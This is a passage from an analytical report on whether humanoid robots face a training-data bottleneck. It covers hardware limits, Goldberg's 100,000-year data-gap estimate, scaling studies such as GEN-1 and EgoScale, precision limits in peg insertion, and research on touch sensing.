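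The sprinters also lacked the skill of stopping. Ultra weighs 75 kilograms and can exceed 17 metres per second, so at top speed it has as much kinetic energy as it would after falling almost 15 metres. Several runners in the final, including the champion, hit a padded barrier beyond the finish line. AP reported that sparks flew, staff sprayed fallen robots with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. The race rewarded only a fast finish. Training could also reward braking, but Ultra's lead developer, Jack Guo, wants a lighter robot too.

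### What needs better hardware

Overheating limits how long a humanoid can work. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a robot copies an operator's whole-body movements. They found that the robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Understanding AI that a year or two ago, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60. It now manages 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 of rest, so the share of time it can work has risen from at most about 14 per cent to between 33 and 60 per cent.

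Unitree achieved this by improving the robot's design. Training can help a little, because engineers can penalise wasted energy in the reward, so the robot learns to move more efficiently and produces less heat. But a robot that holds a heavy box in a crouch needs a certain force in its knees, whatever policy controls it. Stronger motors, better cooling and lower weight are ordinary engineering problems, though faster progress in AI may do little to help solve them sooner.

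Falls have both kinds of cause. A policy can learn to recover from a slip or a push, which is why engineers push the simulated robots. It can't recover if the motors lose power, because most legged humanoids have to keep adjusting their joints to stand. Agility once had a few robots whose legs failed when they crouched and worked again when they stood up. Its engineers found that a circuit board had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. More simulated walking wouldn't have revealed this, because the simulation didn't include the cable.

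Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people, and plans to use them outside the enclosures once they can slow or stop when someone comes near. 1X has made its home robot light and soft so that it does less damage if it falls, but is still excluding families with young children from its first home trials. Other companies have replaced the legs with a wheeled base, which stays upright without power but can't climb stairs.

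## Robot training data: the estimated 100,000-year shortage and the results of collecting more

Legged robots avoided the shortage of data by practising in simulation. Simulation works much less well for hands, so robots that handle objects still rely on recordings of real movement. The case for a stall depends heavily on how many recordings they need and how fast people can make them.

### Where the 100,000 years come from

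The best-known estimate comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg teaches robotics at Berkeley and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the training data of a vision-language model, a network trained on text and images. The largest collection of teleoperated robot recordings reported at the time held about one year of data and took a little less than a year to gather. At that pace, matching the model's data would take about 100,000 years.

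For text, the reading time is easy to check. A token is about three-quarters of a word, and a typical adult reads around 240 words a minute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 780 million hours ≈ 89,000 years

The 100,000-year estimate assumes that the reader never sleeps, so it amounts to about 877 million hours at 8,766 hours a year. Construction Physics reports that the largest current models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is about the right size.

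The comparison assumes that people keep collecting robot data at the 2025 rate, that only recordings of robots count, and that robots need as much data as language models do.

Collection has already sped up. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manual work, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours each week. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, roughly what that rate implies. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the developers of a later model, Dyna-2, used a million hours of video from head-mounted cameras.

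Goldberg's total is still about 1,750 times Generalist's half a million hours. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, the company would need nearly 1,700 years to collect the rest, or about 11 years if its data doubled every year. Language models' training data has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to Construction Physics, and at that pace, collection would take a little over five years. The 100,000-year figure is based on one year's rate of collection, so it is less useful as a forecast.

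Strictly, none of Generalist's hours count towards Goldberg's total, because he wanted video paired with a robot's motor commands. The company says it pretrained GEN-0 and its successor without any robot data. The data came from people who wore cheap recording devices while they worked. This greatly reduces the cost, because many people can record at once without waiting for anyone to build a robot. About 440,000 people working full time could record 877 million hours in one year. At an illustrative price of $10 an hour, that would cost roughly $9 billion. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). If recordings of people can replace most recordings of robots, closing the gap would be expensive but affordable.

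### Do robots need as much data as language models?

Goldberg suspects that robots need more training data. In an interview published in The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he argued that training a robot is much more complex than training a language model.

Robots may also need less data than the estimate suggests, because it uses a recent, very large language model for comparison. GPT-3, which could already write fluent text, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which a person could read in about 1,800 years. By that measure, the target is 16 million hours, and Generalist already has 3 per cent of it. A robot that clears tables also doesn't need most of a language model's training text, such as tax law and football results. And vision-language-action models already get much of their general knowledge from text and images.

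How people learn is a further reason to doubt the target. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of Generalist's dataset, and can learn in a minute to load an unfamiliar dishwasher. But evolution shaped the brain that does this learning, and today's networks learn far less from each hour. The comparison shows that it is possible to learn from little data, but not that existing methods can do so.

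Hours are also a poor measure of training data. A person reads about 14,000 words in an hour. A robot that acts 100 times a second produces 360,000 actions in that time, but nearly all of them closely resemble the one before. *Physical AI* points out that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data, and the benefit of training a language model on the same text falls rapidly after about four passes. A thousand hours of folding the same towel might teach a robot little more than ten hours would.

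Experiments can come closer to settling how much data robots need than any conversion from reading time can, because they measure how quickly robots improve as their data grows.

### What each source of data leaves out

Teleoperation data most closely matches what a robot will have to do, because it records the robot's own movements. Collecting it is slow, since each hour of data requires an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. According to *Physical AI*, a complete two-armed setup costs about $20,000, and 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording the 76,000 demonstrations in the well-known DROID dataset. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they are clumsy at delicate work. Brian Potter, who writes Construction Physics, believes that only a fraction of what operators record is useful.

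A person can record training data without a robot by doing the job with a hand-held copy of the robot's two-fingered gripper, fitted with a camera. The device costs a few hundred dollars. In one project, three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places using 12 hours of labour in total, or about half a minute per demonstration. The recordings contain nothing about the robot's arm, so the robot may be unable to make a movement that was easy for the person. They also don't include the forces applied, unless the gripper has touch sensors.

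People can record demonstrations with their own hands while wearing a head-mounted camera. In the EgoMimic project, an hour of this recording yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation. But the video doesn't show how hard the fingers press or what commands a robot would need to do the same thing, and a human hand differs from any robot's.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, some of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. Goldberg doubted that this would help, because software can't recover exact finger movements from ordinary video, and he expected no solution in the foreseeable future. Later work partly answers this objection. Ma and colleagues trained mainly on internet video, using software's rough estimates of wrist positions, and their robots still improved. They started with 104,000 hours from five datasets and kept 50,000, after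 removing stretches in which the hands left the picture, the tracking jumped or nobody was doing anything. Raw hours can therefore overstate the amount of usable video by a factor of two.

Simulation can supply almost any quantity of training data. NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human work, in 11 hours. But contact is hard to simulate, and *Physical AI* reports that simulated data has worked best on tasks where success depends on geometry. In one study of four such tasks, fewer than 1,600 simulated demonstrations were as useful as 200 real ones. That ratio is excellent given how quickly simulated demonstrations can be generated, but it is unlikely to hold for handling wet dishes or a bag of flour, which are harder to simulate.

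Robots in commercial use record the right kind of data while earning money. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data, or nearly 200,000 hours, in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages at about seven seconds each. That is not far short of Generalist's collection in November 2025, but all of it comes from handling packages. Most industrial robots repeat one movement all day, and their owners save little of the data.

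The cheaper sources therefore tend to leave out more of the information the robot needs, especially about force. Developers increasingly combine sources, using a lot of cheap data to teach general skills and a little robot data to adapt those skills to a particular machine.

### Prediction error falls steadily

Most studies of robot data measure prediction error. Researchers give the model a recording it was not trained on, have it predict the next movement, and compare the prediction with what the person or robot did. This is easy to do because no robot has to move during the test.

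Generalist pretrained versions of its GEN-0 model on different fractions of its data. It then trained each version a little further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The more pretraining data a version had seen, the lower its error was on all 16. The errors followed a power law:

error = (D₀ ÷ D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, D₀ is a constant and α has the same role as b in the earlier formula. The equation has no term for a floor, so a good fit shows that the company had not yet reached one, but not that none exists.

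The size of the network mattered too. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, which Generalist calls ossification, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. A laboratory that could afford only the small models might have blamed the plateau on the data or the method, when a bigger network was enough to get past it. Size mattered less in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which compared models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on 20,000 hours of hand-held gripper data. The differences between them were smaller than those produced by changing the amount of data. The two results are compatible if networks reach their capacity only when the dataset is very large.

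The clearest measurement comes from researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, and tested how well it predicted the movements of wrists and fingers in 2,000 new recordings. The errors fit this formula almost perfectly:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

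D is presumably in thousands of hours. The paper gives it in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. With D in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000.

By the definition used in this report, returns diminished in this range, because each equal gain took twice as many hours as the last. Zheng and colleagues saw no evidence of diminishing returns, but they mean that each doubling of the data helped as much as the one before. Going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 lowered the error by about 0.002, and by the end the same improvement took another 10,000 hours. The straight line would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then, at less than a three-hundredth of Goldberg's total.

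Video of people can also compete with recordings of robots as training data. *HumanScale* (2026) compared the two for pretraining and found that error after further training on a robot was still falling at 5,000 hours of human video, the most it tested.

A robot policy with lower prediction error can still perform worse. In a study called robomimic, the version of a policy with the lowest error did significantly worse at its tasks than the version that succeeded most often. One reason is that a robot's mistakes change the situations it faces next, while a prediction test uses a correct recording for every prediction. Zheng and colleagues found that lower error went with better performance on a real robot, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas robomimic compared versions saved at different points in training. Prediction error may be a fair guide to the value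 of more data, even if it is a poor way to choose which version to put in a robot.

### Success at tasks rises more slowly

The widest survey of task success is *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, by Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson, who also led the 2021 warning about the computing costs of deep learning. They reviewed 327 papers and found that 13 per cent tested how performance changed with scale. For each experiment with at least three measurements, they fitted the failure rate with a power law that levels off at a minimum.

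Across 131 experiments that varied the amount of data, b averaged 0.276, with a median of 0.217. At the median, halving failures takes about 24 times as much data. For tasks and settings that had appeared in training, b averaged 0.389, which means halving failures takes about 6 times as much data. For unfamiliar ones, it averaged only 0.155, which means about 88 times as much. The 88-fold figure is the relevant one for a capable humanoid, because it has to cope with unfamiliar places.

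These exponents are rough. A power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit many sets of three measurements exactly even if the power law is wrong. The typical experiment increased its data only tenfold. Sartor and Thompson focused on the 87 per cent of experiments in which b lay between 0 and 1, which leaves out cases where more data didn't help. Across experiments, the best success rates averaged 67 per cent, far below the 99 per cent or more that they say factories and homes often require.

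Three newer studies cover much more data. Zheng and colleagues tested *EgoScale* on a wheeled humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot had to roll up a T-shirt, separate one card from a deck, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap and transfer liquid with a syringe. Most tasks came with 100 teleoperated demonstrations. As the amount of human video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The scores include credit for partial progress, so they aren't success rates, and each average is based on only about 20 attempts per task.

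*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports a harder test, in which a robot attempted 100 tasks with new objects, backgrounds and lighting, and no extra training for any of them. Increasing the training data from 300 to 30,000 hours raised the success rate from 17.1 to 44.1 per cent. On a second robot, which supplied less than 2 per cent of the data, the rate rose from 13.4 to 31.1 per cent. Much of what the model had learned from other robots therefore carried over to this one. The robots did best at the skills the data covered most thoroughly.

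Ma and colleagues, most of them at universities, found similarly modest gains. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success at 20 real tasks from 20 to 30.5 per cent, again without extra training on those tasks. In simulation, success in changed conditions rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied the data, and it rose faster when the extra hours brought new tasks and scenes. The benefit was much larger when the team also trained the robot on the tasks it was tested on. With a different tablecloth and lighting, average success at four tasks was 2.5 per cent without the human video and 67.5 per cent with it.

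AgiBot's result allows a rough estimate of b. Failures fell from 82.9 to 55.9 per cent while the data grew a hundredfold:

b = ln(82.9 ÷ 55.9) ÷ ln(100) ≈ 0.086

The figures from Ma and colleagues give an exponent of about 0.1. The next table shows how the failure rate would change with such exponents if somebody multiplied Generalist's half a million hours of data by 1,750, enough to close Goldberg's entire gap. The starting failure rate of 50 per cent is hypothetical.

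| Setting | b | Data needed to halve failures | Failure rate after 1,750 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.389 | 6 times | 3% |
| All tasks in the survey | 0.276 | 12 times | 6% |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 88 times | 16% |
| AgiBot's 100 tasks | 0.086 | about 3,000 times | 26% |

If the last row is right, even 100,000 years of data would leave the robot failing about one attempt in four. This is stronger evidence for the stall view than the size of the data gap, because it concerns how well the robot would perform if the gap were closed. Tasks with tight tolerances require even more data.

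Many tasks require several things to go right. A robot that has learned to find a cup, reach it and grip it still fails if it can't let go cleanly, so its failure rate may barely move while it learns most of the skill, and then drop quickly. The last row could therefore be too pessimistic, because its exponent was measured only between 17 and 44 per cent success. Checking this would require measurements at higher success rates.

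*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found that success at 25 tasks on three kinds of robot kept rising, without a plateau, as robot data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

### GEN-1 improved too much for data alone to explain it

In April 2026 Generalist introduced GEN-1 and reported an average success rate of 99 per cent. Its table-top robots had about one hour of training data for each task.

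| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 serviced the vacuum cleaner more than 200 times in a row without human help, and packed 1,800 blocks in another test. It also folded boxes in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. These are large improvements at specific jobs, although the company chose the tasks and notes that not every task reached 99 per cent success.

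More data can explain only a small part of the change. The average failure rate fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent while the dataset slightly less than doubled. For the extra data alone to produce that drop, the exponent b would have to be nearly 6, about 20 times the average in Sartor and Thompson's survey. With their average exponent, the extra hours would have reduced failures from 36 to about 30 per cent.

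Generalist credits the rest to better pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance, changes in how the model runs on the robot, and more computing, but doesn't separate their effects. If the company applied known methods well, GEN-1 supports the sufficiency view, much as reasoning models did for language, but if one of the methods was an important new insight, GEN-1 supports the opposite conclusion. Either way, a forecaster who looked only at the data would have missed most of the improvement.

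The large pretraining set still seems to have been necessary. Without it, the success rate on the same tasks was 19 per cent. One hour of recordings per task is very little, and earlier models that exceeded 90 per cent had relied on large amounts of teleoperation.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

Each new task also requires less data than before. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model with a 30-second memory. An operator places one recorded demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, in that memory, and the robot tries the task without any change to the model's parameters. It succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average across ten tasks, including opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet.

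The average rose to 83 per cent after the model was given about 50 demonstrations, or five minutes of data, and its parameters were adjusted slightly ten times. Training a robot model on a new task has typically taken tens of thousands of such adjustments. These ten changed the parameters by less than 0.15 per cent, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

Some of the robot's behaviour went beyond the demonstrations. After being trained to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it did the same with a banana. When it had a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched the training data and found nothing closely similar.

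The model's ability to learn from demonstrations in its memory appeared during more than eight months of pretraining, without Generalist training it to do so, as similar abilities had in GPT-3. This is encouraging for the sufficiency view because it suggests that a model with enough general training data needs little extra data for each new task. At five minutes each, 10,000 tasks would need only about 830 hours of recording. However, the company also changed the model's design and training methods during those months, so the result does not isolate the effect of scale. The tasks were also short and simple, and the robot failed at opening jars 17 per cent of the time, so it is still far from doing a whole chore unsupervised.

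*EgoScale* gives some support from outside the company. Its robot scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles with the same amount of data for each bottle. It first had to train on 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings from matching table-top scenes. Models that skipped this stage or the large-scale video failed. A small amount of matched robot data made the cheap human data much more useful.

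### Goldberg's remedy: robots that work first and learn later

Goldberg does not expect a permanent stall. He accepts what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods fed with data eventually beat hand-designed ones. But he worries that the public and investors may lose patience before general-purpose robots arrive.

He therefore wants companies to start with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, using geometry and physics for the parts they understand, such as planning an arm's path, and learning for the parts they don't. They would then have a robot good enough to sell for one job, and could use the data it records to improve it and help it learn related jobs. Ambi's sorting machines, for example, drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in when needed. The company has since used their data to help develop machines that stack packages,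 a very different skill.

Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record about 58 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's total in 15 years. A hundred thousand would reach it in 18 months. But somebody would first have to sell ten thousand robots useful enough for people to buy. The data would also have to cover varied tasks, since Ambi's 22 years of recordings are of little help in teaching a robot to make a bed.

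Robots learn from work most easily when they can detect whether they succeeded. A gripper can sense whether it is holding something, which is why several early projects taught robots to pick things up. One of them, QT-Opt, used more than 580,000 attempts and reached 96 per cent success with unfamiliar objects. A robot has no such simple way to detect that a kitchen is clean. Robots learn faster when they share experience, but the speed-up is smaller than the increase in the number of robots. In one experiment described in *Physical AI*, a single robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80 per cent success, and four robots learning together took 72.

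Goldberg is a founder of Ambi, so he has a stake in this argument. Waymo, his other example, has moved closer to end-to-end training, which fits his prediction that learning will gradually replace hand-built parts. His plan needs no scientific discovery, so it is compatible with the sufficiency view as long as "existing methods" includes conventional engineering. However, it conflicts with the stronger claim that end-to-end training alone is the quickest route.

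### Forethought's reply: algorithms that need less data

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that today's algorithms would need an enormous amount of data to learn every job. But it predicts that AI systems will become better than people at AI research and then design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

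After that, collecting data would be quick. For each job, a thousand people could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of working experience, at eight hours a day. Counting 24 hours a day, as Goldberg does, that is about 80 years, or 700,000 hours, slightly more than Generalist had for all tasks together in April 2026.

Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer badly. This is its reply to the objection that an algorithm developed on computer tasks might not work in a kitchen. A network trained on chess can't play Go, for example, but AlphaZero learned both games with the same algorithm. The transformer was first used to process text and is now also used to process images and control robots. Researchers could check for such transfer by developing a method on some digital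 tasks and testing it on very different ones, along with a few physical tasks.

The argument is plausible for algorithms in general but was not written with robots in mind. Cameras don't record how hard a hand grips, and a better algorithm can't recover information that is missing from its data. A robot could learn this by practising, but practice happens in real time and can break the objects it handles. Forethought is also unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, and thinks data shortages could significantly delay AI's takeover of AI research.

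Even if Forethought's argument is right, it depends on another important idea. An algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person would be one of the most important ideas in the history of the field, whether a human or an AI thought of it. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that progress will stall, but not a reason to think that published methods are enough. In the table of four possible futures, it belongs in the cell where existing methods fall short and new ideas keep coming.

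## Inserting pegs and using touch: how the cost of precision rises

Most studies of robot data measure how well a robot copes with variety, such as new rooms and objects. Precision is a separate problem. A robot that is off by a centimetre can still fold a towel, but it can't plug in a lamp, however familiar the lamp is.

### The price of a tighter hole

Xu and colleagues measured how much more training data a robot needs when a task demands more precision. They kept the learning algorithm fixed and varied the accuracy that a simulated arm needed and the number of demonstrations it learned from. The algorithm, diffusion policy, is a standard form of imitation learning that starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. The arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, stack two slender blocks, or roll a ball through a circular target. The permitted error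 P was, respectively, the clearance between peg and hole, half the width of the blocks' base, or the radius of the target. The team did more than 100 training runs, each taking about 20 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

For any given P, failures followed the power law from the start of this report, written here with logarithms:

log(1 − success rate) = a × log N + b

N is the number of demonstrations. The slope a is the negative of the earlier exponent, and b is now a constant that sets the overall level of failure. Halving the failures therefore takes 2^(1/|a|) times as much data, whatever the base of the logarithm.

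With a clearance of 10 mm, the exponent a was −0.72, so halving the failures takes about 2.6 times as much data (2^(1/0.72)). With a clearance of 4 mm, a was −0.19, so halving them takes about 38 times as much (2^(1/0.19)).

| Clearance | a | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 2.6 times | 24 times |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 3.3 times | 53 times |
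| 6 mm | −0.49 | 4.1 times | 110 times |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 38 times | 180,000 times |

Tightening the hole from 5 mm to 4 mm multiplies the data needed for a tenfold improvement by about 250. Stacking was even harder. With the narrowest blocks, a was only −0.06, so halving the failures would take roughly 100,000 times as much data.

### A limit that moves

The second law gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed success rate, such as 90 per cent, as the permitted error shrinks:

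log N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the chosen success rate. The constant c is the limit of the system's precision. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the amount of data needed. At or below c, no amount of data is enough. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm.

Suppose that going from a very loose hole to one with 10 mm of clearance doubles the number of demonstrations needed. A 10 mm clearance is 7.65 mm above the limit and a 4 mm clearance is 1.65 mm above it, so the fraction is 4.6 times as large at 4 mm. The number of demonstrations then doubles 4.6 times, to about 25 times as many as for the very loose hole. At 3 mm it doubles nearly 12 times, to about 3,500 times as many, and at 2.5 mm it doubles 51 times, to more than anyone could record.

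The exponents in the first law point to a similar limit. They shrink from 0.35 at 5 mm to 0.19 at 4 mm. A straight line through those two values reaches zero at about 2.8 mm, where extra data would make no difference.

How strongly this supports the stall view depends on what sets c. Xu and colleagues changed one part of the peg system at a time and estimated the limit again.

| System | Limit c |
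|---|---|
| Original | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variety in the starting conditions | 1.00 mm |

Without the wrist camera, a 4 mm hole is only 0.15 mm above the limit. More surprisingly, the better demonstrations came from a less reliable program. The original scripted program made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole before pushing the peg in, and with 5 mm of clearance it succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. Its replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only the successes. The original demonstrations were worse for training because they showed different actions in situations that looked alike. When the peg is at the mouth of the hole, the policy's input doesn't indicate whether to correct again or push.

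The last row of the table is weaker evidence because it reports results for the same robot on an easier version of the task. In that version, only the objects' positions varied, while the original also varied their angles and sizes.

The laws may not show up at all if the network is too small. In the ball task, more data hardly improved success until the researchers enlarged the network. The failures then followed a power law almost exactly.

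The direction in which the limits moved is more trustworthy than their exact values. All the experiments were simulated, and each point comes from one training run, so luck could have shifted it. The team scored each policy by its three best evaluations during training, which overstates its performance. Some of the data requirements behind the second law are extrapolations from the first. The tightest hole tested had 4 mm of clearance, so no experiment reached the 2.35 mm limit. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the peg's 15 points come from five straight lines, each defined by two numbers, and the formula has seven adjustable numbers to match those ten.

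### Brooks's argument about touch

The simulated arm had cameras but no sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids trained mainly on video will fail without it, however much video their makers collect. Brooks has built robots for decades. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

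He accepts that end-to-end training transformed speech, vision and language. But in each case, he says, engineers first gave the network the right data in the right form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Image networks check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, a design researchers borrowed from studies of cat and monkey brains. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

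People rely heavily on touch. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them respond to the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. A video of the hand records none of these signals, yet Figure and Tesla have both announced plans to train their humanoids on such videos.

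Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. A typical policy turns what the robot senses now into its next movement. He thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and that researchers still have to find out how a robot could learn to do the same. If he is right, an important idea is missing, which is a more serious problem for the sufficiency view than missing data.

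The match film doesn't settle whether dexterity requires touch, because the woman did light the match and had learned how with working fingertips. One of Brooks's readers objected that a program that never had touch might learn to manage with other signals. Another pointed out that sceptics once made a similar argument about language models, which have no experience of the things that words refer to. A third mentioned a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the right one.

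### Robots with and without touch

Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute have since tried something close to the bag. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to take a marker out of an opaque bag, push a plug into a socket and wipe a whiteboard. For each task, the researchers trained four policies on the same set of about 200 demonstrations. The policies differed in whether they received wrist-camera images and readings from pressure pads on the gripper's two fingers, but all four had images from two cameras further away. The table gives the success rates over 60 attempts.

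| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Plug into socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in every case, although the difference on the plug could be due to chance. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to place a rigid block in a box, where the cameras captured nearly everything that mattered.

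The Toyota team achieved these gains without a new learning method. They used a policy design from 2023, converted each pad's 32-by-16 grid of pressure readings into a greyscale image, and fed it to a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

Touch matters even more when parts fit tightly. In *ContactDP*, Xing, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to join electrical connectors with clearances of a few hundredths of a millimetre. They used diffusion policy, the same algorithm as in the peg experiments, with 100 demonstrations for each of three connectors. With only a camera, the arm succeeded in 40 to 70 per cent of attempts. A force sensor at the wrist raised this to between 87 and 93 per cent. Adding soft fingertip pads that record how their surface deforms raised it to between 96 and 100 per cent.

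Even the camera-only arm was working at clearances far below 2.35 mm, so that limit can't be a property of the algorithm. The comparison does favour the real arm. It started with the connector already in its grip, the policy only had to shift the connector without turning it, and a conventional controller kept the pushing gentle. The sufficiency view allows engineers to narrow the job like this, but doing so makes the robot less general. On three connectors it had not trained on, the arm with touch succeeded in 29, 36 and 67 per cent of attempts. Ten demonstrations with the second connector raised its success rate from 36 to 90 per cent.

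Trial and error can take precision further than imitation alone. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) combines touch, imitation and reinforcement learning, and reports 67 per cent success with 0.05 mm of clearance. In a March 2026 post on precise manipulation, Physical Intelligence describes robots that used reinforcement learning to improve at the hardest stage of each of four tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an ethernet cable and plugging in a power cord.

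A general language model can use touch too. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra control a simulated arm without extra training for robotics. The model first studied expert demonstrations and wrote itself a guide to the task. It then inserted a tube into a hole in 99 of 100 attempts with touch, compared with 31 of 100 without it. In the paper's example of a failure without touch, the arm kept pressing down, pulling back and trying again at almost the same angle. With touch, it tested different directions and continued in the one that met the least resistance. Brooks thought robots would have to learn to adjust their plans by touch, and this behaviour resembles that, although simulated touch is cleaner than real touch.

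Touch sensors don't always help. *TacO* (2026) compared several types and found that all of them improved plug insertion, but with one type, a robot did worse at picking up and placing objects than with vision alone. A sensor also changes the surface of the finger. Objects turned less easily in the grip of the high-friction sensors, so some tasks failed for reasons unrelated to the sensor readings.

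### Touch as a teacher

Some robots gain most of the benefit of touch without sensors on their fingers. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a "teacher" policy that received both images and touch. They then trained a "student" that received only the images and the robot's own position, and rewarded it for matching the teacher's movements and internal calculations. On four real tasks, the student succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary camera-only policy and 76 per cent for the teacher. *PredTac* (2026) used a network that predicts touch readings from images. Robots succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with the predicted readings, 72 per cent with real touch and 21 per cent with vision alone.

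These results support Brooks's claim about data, because the camera-only robots improved only after somebody had recorded touch for them to learn from. But they weaken his claim that a dexterous robot must have rich touch sensors of its own. The images evidently contained much of the necessary information, such as an object tilting when it meets an edge, but ordinary demonstrations had not taught the policies to use it. A camera is still unlikely to replace touch inside a closed bag.

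### People have started to record touch

*OPENTOUCH* (December 2025) describes its dataset as the first to record vision, touch and hand position together in everyday settings. The dataset contains about five hours of recordings. By October 2026, two groups had each collected far more using pressure-sensing gloves.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TouchScale*, recorded 500 hours of people doing things like pouring, wiping and wringing out cloths. They used the recordings to give a robot policy extra training, then trained it on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four tasks. Average success was 22.5 per cent without the glove data, 30 per cent with a fifth of it and 57.5 per cent with all of it. Failures therefore fell from 70 to 42.5 per cent while the data grew fivefold:

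b = ln(70 ÷ 42.5) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.31

Here b is the exponent from the start of the report. At this value, halving the failures takes about nine times as much data. The value is close to the average of 0.276 in Sartor and Thompson's survey of robot experiments, but there were only 80 attempts at each data size, so the true exponent could be quite different. The experiment also has no version trained on the same video without touch, so some of the gain may come from the video.

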